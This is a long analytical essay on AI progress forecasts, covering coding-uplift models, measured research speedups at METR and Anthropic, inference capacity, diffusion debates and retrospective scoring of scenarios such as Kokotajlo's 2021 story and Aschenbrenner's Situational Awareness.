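The group gives coding uplift the most weight. All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, takes this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. I think this agreement is weaker evidence than he does, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

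### Working the uplift model

The AI Futures Project also offers a version simple enough for a pocket calculator. If AI lets engineers work twice as fast, coding uplift is 2. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this excess grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting in August 2026, it would reach 19 in May 2028. The table shows other inputs with the same threshold.

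| Present uplift | Doubling time (months) | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 28 | December 2028 |
| 2 | 8 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.4 | 8 | 45 | May 2030 |

The date changes surprisingly little with the present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and even using that value delays the date by less than two years. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters more because it multiplies everything else.

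It is also the input with the weakest support. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo uses five months in deference to colleagues. But the 1.25 is a median among selected heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is an average from a later survey, so some of the growth may come from comparing different groups of people.

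All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. The group admits it hadn't been clear about this. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small departure from this assumption, and a law or treaty could cause a large one.

The forecasters have other doubts. Lifland sets his dates later than the model's because it may contain undiscovered mistakes and training data could run short. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks better. Brendan Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60%. He also worries about research steps that must happen one after another. Until recently, the model left out the time needed to retrain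 an AI before it can benefit from new algorithms. It still leaves out AI that designs better chips or builds them faster, which would speed up the later stages.

### A smaller model with a later date

Thomas Kwa of METR built the simpler model in about 15 hours in February 2026. It has eight parameters and doesn't include time horizons or treat research taste separately. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the model, AI finishes those tasks so quickly that people spend all their time on the rest, so their labour counts for 1/(1 − f) times as much. That factor is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

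The median simulation passes 99% automation around 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output.

A rough calculation explains the date. Another parameter sets how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks, and at the middle of its range, going from 50% to 99% takes about 500,000 times as much. METR assumes that in 2026 compute grows 2.6-fold and algorithms improve fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that pace, a 500,000-fold increase takes about five years, so existing trends would nearly reach 99% by that date without any acceleration. In the simulations, AI's help mostly makes up for slower growth in chips and for ideas getting harder to find, and software improves very fast but slower than exponentially.

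The date of 99% automation moves most when the S-curve is flatter or ideas become harder to find more quickly. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, delays that date to 2034. The date passes 2036 only when β is high and automation is slow. The weight on labour hardly affects the date because labour and compute both grow quickly in these simulations, so shifting weight between them changes little. The weight would matter a great deal if the supply of chips stopped growing, as in an explosion on fixed chips.

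Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. I think this claim is stronger than Kwa's model supports. The model's inputs are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses", and nobody can test it against past data because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model does show that a scenario can reach very high automation in the early 2030s without assuming an explosion.

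### Can a million researchers work at once?

The equation for research effort implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress, however little time they had, which few people would defend. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

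Copying also works less well for research than for production, because a second identical factory doubles the output of robots while a second team that writes the same paper adds nothing new. A million AI researchers help only if they can divide a problem into parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Experiments set another limit, since each step of a training run has to wait for the one before.

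Trammell therefore adds the ability to divide and recombine work as a separate input, and assumes that progress is limited by either this ability or raw research effort, whichever is scarcer. If the ability improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it lags behind the workforce but still improves faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves more slowly than that, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

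This is a strong objection to forecasts of what happens after full automation, but a weaker one to forecasts of when it arrives, because today's laboratories don't have millions of AI researchers to coordinate. AIs may also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without training. Research can also speed up because the AIs get smarter, which doesn't require dividing the work among more of them.

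Nobody has measured how quickly this ability improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would show the team size at which extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

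Other researchers have called for experiments on the rest of the loop, because estimates of r rely on counts of published papers or on a single average rate of algorithmic progress. A laboratory could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much the researchers improve the software. It could also check how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. This second test is expensive because it needs training runs as large as those for the leading models.

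### How much faster is research already?

The most careful experiments have found the smallest speedups from AI. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks with or without AI, chosen at random, and the tasks done with AI took 19% longer. The developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Tasks with AI took 18% less time among developers who had been in the first study and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

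These results probably understate the benefit, because the experiment missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

Surveys can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported that its Claude models made them 50% more productive, and by spring 2026 they reported a fourfold gain. METR (2026) considers such a survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey of engineers and researchers, METR (2026) found that people reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of the gap may arise because people use AI for extra, less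 valuable work, such as building dashboards they would otherwise have skipped.

Company records avoid the problem of faulty memories. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the second quarter, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) asked what this implies for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half hasn't sped up, a standard formula from economics gives

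researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The result barely changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than in the formula. The eightfold rise in code also rules out a strict bottleneck, where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because the other half of the work would still take as long.

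More code may not mean more research, though. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose, and people ask it for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. If AI's code is 1.8 times as long, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

| Evidence | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised tasks, early 2025 | Time per coding task | 0.84 |
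| Randomised tasks, late 2025 (METR) | Time per coding task | 1.04 to 1.22 |
| Survey, early 2026 (METR) | Value of a person's work | 1.4 to 2 |
| Code output, mid-2026 (Kwa) | A researcher's total output | 2.5 |
| Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 4 |

Part of the spread comes from real improvement, since the models of mid-2026 are much better than those of 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two generations by asking people to speed up a script for training a model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. Everyone in the experiment had AI, so this gain is on top of whatever speedup Opus 4.6 already provided. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, whose result a computer can easily check.

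#### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out whether better models are arriving sooner, which none of the figures above measures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

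This is the best evidence so far that the loop has started, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also mainly covers well-defined tasks, where AI has improved fastest.

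AI's share of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but laboratories also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more experimental compute. Counting that compute brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop depends on buying chips and would weaken if they ran short.

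The AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward sharply in response to METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody slows development substantially. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

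The speed-up of 1.7 is plausible, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. With Greenblatt's weight on labour, researchers would have to be 2.6 times as productive to produce that speed-up, which is close to Kwa's 2.5. With a weight of a third, they would have to be 4.9 times as productive, which is more than even Anthropic's staff reported. If AI accounts for at most half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the speed-up is no more than about 1.45. If the estimate that includes other developers' models is right, the speed-up is about 1.3.

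A single disputed number is weak evidence for moving a forecast by a year or more, but a model that gave the observed pace less than a 1 in 25 chance does need changing. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the researchers also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

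## How do more capable models turn into effects on the world?

An AI that outperformed every human researcher would first change the company that built it. Its effects elsewhere would depend on how many copies the company could run, which jobs the copies could do, and how quickly other people put them to work. A compute forecast directly helps estimate only the number of copies.

### From chips to copies

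The chips that train a model can run many copies of it afterwards. Steinhardt estimated how many in a 2023 forecast, *What will GPT 2030 look like*. He put the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, which comes to 2.6 × 10⁸ tokens a year without sleep. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process a token, so its training compute would cover

3.1 × 10²³ / 3.5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10¹¹ tokens

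or about 3,400 years of nonstop thinking. In working years of 2,000 hours, that is about 15,000.

Whatever the model's size, the compute used to train it is enough to run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, so more training text means more copies. For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 33,000 times GPT-3's. The best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so it would be about 180 times larger. OpenAI had also made GPT-3 four times too large for its compute, so it was trained on only a quarter of the best amount of text. Together, these factors give 2.5 million years of thinking. Steinhardt lowered his estimate to 1.8 million because text might run short, and gave even odds that the true figure would fall between 400,000 and 10 million.

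| Model | Tokens covered by its training compute | Years of nonstop human thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, at 20 training tokens per parameter | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 640,000 |
| Steinhardt's 2030 model | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 million |

The figure for Astra is only a rough guide, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size and reinforcement learning doesn't follow the threefold rule.

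The number of copies that can run at once is the years of thinking divided by the length of the training run. A run that finishes sooner needs more chips, and those chips can run more copies. Steinhardt's 1.8 million years correspond to 1.5 million copies at human speed if training takes 1.2 years, and to 9 million if it takes 2.4 months.

The owner can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Steinhardt expected models to write five times as fast as people think. Spreading each copy over more chips could make it k² times faster, but would divide total output by k. Setting k to 5 would turn 1.8 million copies at five times human speed into 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's thinking in three days. Steinhardt gives 360,000 copies for this case, but that doesn't follow from his rule.

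### Why agents need more than arithmetic

In practice, memory limits the number of copies more than arithmetic does. To write one token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about everything in the user's session so far. Many users can share one reading of the parameters, but each session has its own stored data.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated this for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. Reading the parameters takes 0.9 milliseconds, however many users share the read. A session of 8,500 tokens adds 265 megabytes to read for each new token, and one of 128,000 tokens would add about 4 gigabytes. After correcting for real-world inefficiencies, Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second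 for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests that agents make. At Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed, those rates are equivalent to 2.4 billion and 60 million people thinking.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than its raw computing power, because newer chips do more arithmetic and also have faster memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes Nvidia's own tests, in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the older H200 ran 1.4.

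*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) applies benchmarks like these to the chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 to 2027. It estimates that these chips could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents, which implies about 33 million GB300s. With the most capable models, it estimates that the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week instead of 40, so this would take roughly 33 million to 167 million agents, or one to five per chip.

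The value of the hours AI systems work depends on the price of that work. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If prices fell tenfold first, the same work would bring in only $260 billion to $530 billion. A large fall is likely, because the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough demand or a glut of agents. In its earlier article, Epoch AI expected a shortage of capacity, since token use was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. Much of the growth in token use came from software engineers, and use in other occupations may not grow the same way.

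### What extra copies can't speed up

Steinhardt named three limits on this digital workforce. Its skills differ from human ones, it has to wait for experiments, and it can work alone for only so long before someone has to check or redirect it. He therefore expected the largest effects in mathematics, where thinking and writing are enough and a computer can check the result.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes a similar distinction between desk research, which people do at a computer, and experimental research, which needs a laboratory, a clinic or fieldwork. Suppose a drug takes two years of reading, design and analysis, two years of laboratory work, and six years of clinical trials and regulatory review. Even if AI did all the desk work instantly, the drug would still take eight years. A trial that tests whether patients survive for five years has to last at least five years.

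AI can raise the output of experimental research without shortening individual projects. If AI picked better drug candidates, so that one in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. A scenario that assumes faster science should therefore specify whether each project takes less time or more projects succeed, because only shorter projects make the first results arrive sooner.

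Researchers' disclosures fit this distinction fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Among new biology papers, 17% acknowledge using language models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists use them for literature reviews, writing and coding, which are all desk work.

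Reliability limits the use of AI even when nobody has to run an experiment. If a report takes 30 minutes to write and 10 to check, someone who has to check every AI-written report can at most triple their output, no matter how fast the AI writes. Most employers still need those checks, since none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work in November 2026 met its standard for an employee. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and insurers may require checks for years after they are no longer necessary.

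### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think delays like these will determine how quickly AI affects the world. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies turn it into products such as a code editor, and people gradually adopt the products and then adapt their work to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and says tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

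"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity rose much later, after they had rebuilt their factories around electric power. Such reorganisation takes time, however good the technology is. If a firm needs three years to reorganise its work and a new generation of models appears every six months, the firm will finish with a process designed for models six generations old.

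Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people shouldn't worry so much about how fast capabilities improve. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives companies and governments many chances to shape the outcome. The guide extends this argument to self-improving AI, because many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside it.

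The comparison with electricity is limited because an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, while an AI agent can do some of the work needed to adopt it. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it can operate existing programs through the screen. The more of this work AI can do, the less we can infer from how long factories took to adopt electricity. An agent would still need permission to see the records, and someone would still have to answer for its mistakes.

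### The reply from growth models

Some economists expect a much larger effect once AI can do most kinds of work. *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy that anyone can run on Epoch AI's website, puts this argument into equations. In the model, investment buys effective compute, compute automates tasks, and the extra output funds and encourages more investment.

A simple example shows why growth could accelerate. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI does a share f of them at negligible cost while people move to the rest. Output is then 1/(1 − f) times its level without AI, as with research labour in Kwa's model.

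| Decade | Share of tasks AI can do | Output multiplied by | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 50% | 2 | 7% |
| Second | 50 to 90% | 5 | 17% |
| Third | 90 to 99% | 10 | 26% |

Growth speeds up even though AI takes over fewer additional tasks each decade, because those tasks make up a larger share of the human work that remains. For the same reason, the early effects would be small. If AI could do 5% of tasks, output would be only about 5% higher.

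Broad automation would also justify very large investments. Employers worldwide pay roughly $60 trillion a year for labour. Chips that did a tenth of that work at half the price would generate $3 trillion a year in revenue, about three times what the world spent on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

*GATE* includes obstacles such as slow productivity growth in parts of the economy, frictions in investment, energy limits and the heat that so much computation would produce. The stripped-down version leaves these out and assumes that displaced workers can change occupations immediately, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. The two sides mostly disagree about how fast f will rise and how long people and firms will take to adjust when it does.

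### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Software should show the effects of AI early, because programmers use AI heavily and don't need a laboratory. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

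A simple bottleneck could explain the gap. If coding makes up a share s of the work behind a release and the rest takes as long as before, then

1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8) = 1.3

which gives s = 36%. Programmers would then spend nearly two-thirds of their effort on work that AI hasn't sped up, such as deciding what to build and testing it. The study may miss some of the benefit, because companies don't release the tools they write for themselves.

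Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gap between what a model can do and what reaches users, so their view predicts this kind of result. But growth models with bottlenecks also predict small gains in output while AI automates only part of the work, so the study is weak evidence against *GATE*. It is stronger evidence against using the volume of code to measure economic effect.

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. It is consistent with both the normal-technology view, which predicted no surge by now, and growth models, which predict one only after broad automation. Even if AI caused all of the growth, 2.1% is far below the rates in the table.

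Judging by the leading laboratories' revenue, an effect on national productivity would still be hard to see. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual rate at about $50 billion. Together these are roughly 0.4% of US GDP, and many of the companies' customers are abroad. Customers may get value worth several times what they pay, but that would still be a small part of the economy.

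Revenue growth fits the other side better. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, which is very fast for a technology said to spread at human speed. Its growth then slowed from 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next. Even 47% a quarter is 4.7-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that would bring leading developers to about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. OpenAI isn't growing that fast, since its revenue had barely changed in two months. If Anthropic kept growing at 47% a quarter and OpenAI stayed flat, their combined revenue would reach only about $600 billion a year by then.

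Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that sales measure early adoption, which can be quick, while organisations are slow to adapt how they work. But this makes their view harder to test unless they also say how long adaptation should take. Adoption varies widely between workplaces. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's own researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about once a month. These researchers know the tools well and can change their working methods without asking a regulator.

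#### Misuse has lagged too

Steinhardt also expected the digital workforce to be good at hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack works. Models now have this ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, an openly available model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

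Polls have not yet detected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase. The normal-technology view would predict this, since software companies can respond by releasing fixes sooner. But the polls were only three months apart, people often don't know their data has been stolen, and a survey of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare, very damaging attack.

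### How the effects change the compute path

Revenue is the effect that feeds back most directly into compute, because it helps pay for more. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, well over half its revenue. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million. The company's commitments of about $895 billion equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Annual revenue would reach that amount in less than two years if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but would take about seven years at 10% a quarter.

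Slow adoption can slow the growth of compute, even if the models keep improving. If agents outnumber the jobs that customers can find for them, prices fall, revenue falls short of expectations, and investors finance fewer of the clusters planned for 2029 and 2030. A shortage of agents would raise prices and attract more investment. A scenario can't combine very slow adoption with very fast growth in compute for long unless someone is willing to pay for idle chips.

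Public opinion can affect data-centre construction sooner than revenue does, because data centres need local permission. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) reported that nine candidates in the November 2026 elections for governor wanted to pause new data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 13 states to host 70% of the data-centre capacity that developers plan to add in the US in 2028, and ten of those states were electing governors in 2026.

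With additions growing 2.5-fold a year, pauses that blocked a third of a year's planned additions would set the build-out back by about five months, or less if developers moved to other states. A lasting ban in several large states would matter more, because developers would run short of sites with enough power.

Laws about how people use AI affect compute less directly than laws against large training runs. A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis, for example, doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model, but it reduces how much hospitals will pay for one. That affects compute years later, when developers look for money to build their next data centers. A law against large training runs would limit compute immediately but leave existing models in use, so the effects of those models could keep spreading for years after compute stopped growing.

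## What have published scenarios predicted, and how have they held up?

Several published scenarios give dates and amounts of compute, so we can compare them with what happened. The oldest is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecasts progress to the end of 2027, mainly in its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and Epoch AI published *AI in 2030* that September. The table also includes the Centre for Future Generations' set of five scenarios and *AI 2040*, which recommends a course instead of predicting one.

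| Scenario | Compute path | Key inference | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Largest run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, then a shift away from size | Models become useful once they work for longer and in groups | AI assistants in 2026, but no faster economic growth |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2027 | More compute and better methods repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 |
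| *AI 2027* (2025) | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model finished in late 2025 | AI automates coding, which speeds up AI research | AI better than all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027 |
| *AI in 2030* (2025) | 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Benchmark scores keep following their trends | AI helps with much of the research that people do at a computer |
| Centre for Future Generations' five | Differs between scenarios | Nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI speeds up AI research threefold | Anything from a new slump to runaway self-improvement |
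| *AI 2040* (2026) | Held back by the US and Chinese governments | The two countries can agree on limits and check compliance | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |

The scenarios differ most in how much AI speeds up its own research. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, AI helps a little with designing chips. Aschenbrenner thought millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress in early 2026 is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and by March 2027 it is four times as fast.

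### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. In the story, chatbots are fun but shallow at first. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. The models run as "bureaucracies" of cooperating copies, an idea he also used in his thought experiment. In 2026, AI assistants become good enough for serious jobs.

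His compute figure for 2024 matches Epoch AI's estimate of the largest training runs that August. He was right that developers would turn to longer reasoning. If he thought it would replace larger training runs, he was wrong, because developers kept scaling and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 20 times as much compute as his 2024 figure.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were fully right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions fully right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The technical predictions did better than the social ones, and he tended to underestimate the models. But the grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some predictions, such as "the hype is building", are easy to mark as correct.

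Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He thinks he got the order of developments right, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, then to agents. He says he worked out the order by asking what the obvious next step was, and that he was lucky with the exact years.

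He also names several mistakes. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, and AI propaganda to become so effective that the internet would split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. Neither happened, though he isn't sure how much AI propaganda goes unnoticed.

Kokotajlo was also wrong about how agents would develop. In his story, developers train language models on games, starting with the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. A program called Cicero played Diplomacy well as early as 2022, but it had little to do with later agents, which developers trained on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo now says he should have worked out the costs. Processing video games takes a great many tokens, and an assistant that can play them brings in little extra revenue. His date for useful assistants was still good.

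### Counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner's method is to add up orders of magnitude. In Situational Awareness, he estimates that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, and that better algorithms add another half. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year. For the four years or so between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, his ranges are:

2 to 3 (compute) + 1 to 3 (algorithms) = 3 to 6 orders of magnitude

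His best guess for the total is about five orders of magnitude, slightly more than his components suggest. His best guess for algorithms is two, and he calls a third order of magnitude of compute only plausible. Two each from compute and algorithms would make four. He estimates that GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.5 to 6, so four would fall a little short of the jump he wants to repeat.

He counts one source of progress, "unhobbling", separately because it is hard to convert into compute. Unhobbling means removing obvious handicaps, for instance by letting a model use tools or reason in writing. A model in 2024 could think usefully for a few hundred tokens, which he equates to a few minutes of human work. Millions of tokens would equal months. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute for thinking could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models were similar,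 four orders of magnitude more thinking would be worth about three orders of magnitude more training.

Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to get models to reason through problems at length. OpenAI released its first reasoning model about three months later. That was probably his best prediction, and he couldn't have made it by extrapolating a trend.

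The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument is the step after the addition, where he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size would produce an expert. He admits the comparison is imperfect, but his conclusion depends on it. School ages aren't a unit of ability, and models develop unevenly. For example, a model that can help prove a new theorem but still miscounts mugs doesn't fit anywhere on a scale from preschooler to expert.

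His compute path has held up well. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would multiply GPT-4's compute by 56 over three and a half years, to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026. Astra's estimated total is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth lower. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.2 times Astra's, looks likely by the end of 2027. Reaching 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by then looks unlikely because it would take a run 22 times the size of Astra's.

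The rest of the record is mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade as leading companies kept their methods secret, but in mid-2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind. A reader objected that this gap could still matter a great deal in an arms race, and the author conceded that the prediction was less clearly wrong on that reading. The author runs a website that tracks such predictions and had substantial help from Claude with the research and drafting.

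Claude also did most of the analysis for *How did Leopold do* (2026), which calls revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure that March was $60 billion. That is off by less than a factor of two, a small error for a quantity that was growing several-fold a year. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected the companies and the government to tighten security, but they instead pursued commercial deals and looser export controls.

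His main claim is that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The scorecard left this open in mid-2026 because nobody had shown AI doing research on its own from start to finish. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, which makes the claim more plausible, but human researchers are still in charge of that work, so the speedup doesn't show that AI can do their job.

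### *AI 2027* so far

The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In late 2025, its best public model has taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and the company finishes training a successor, Agent-1, with 4 × 10²⁷. In reality, the first known model to come close to 10²⁷ was Astra, about a year later. No known model has reached Agent-1's size.

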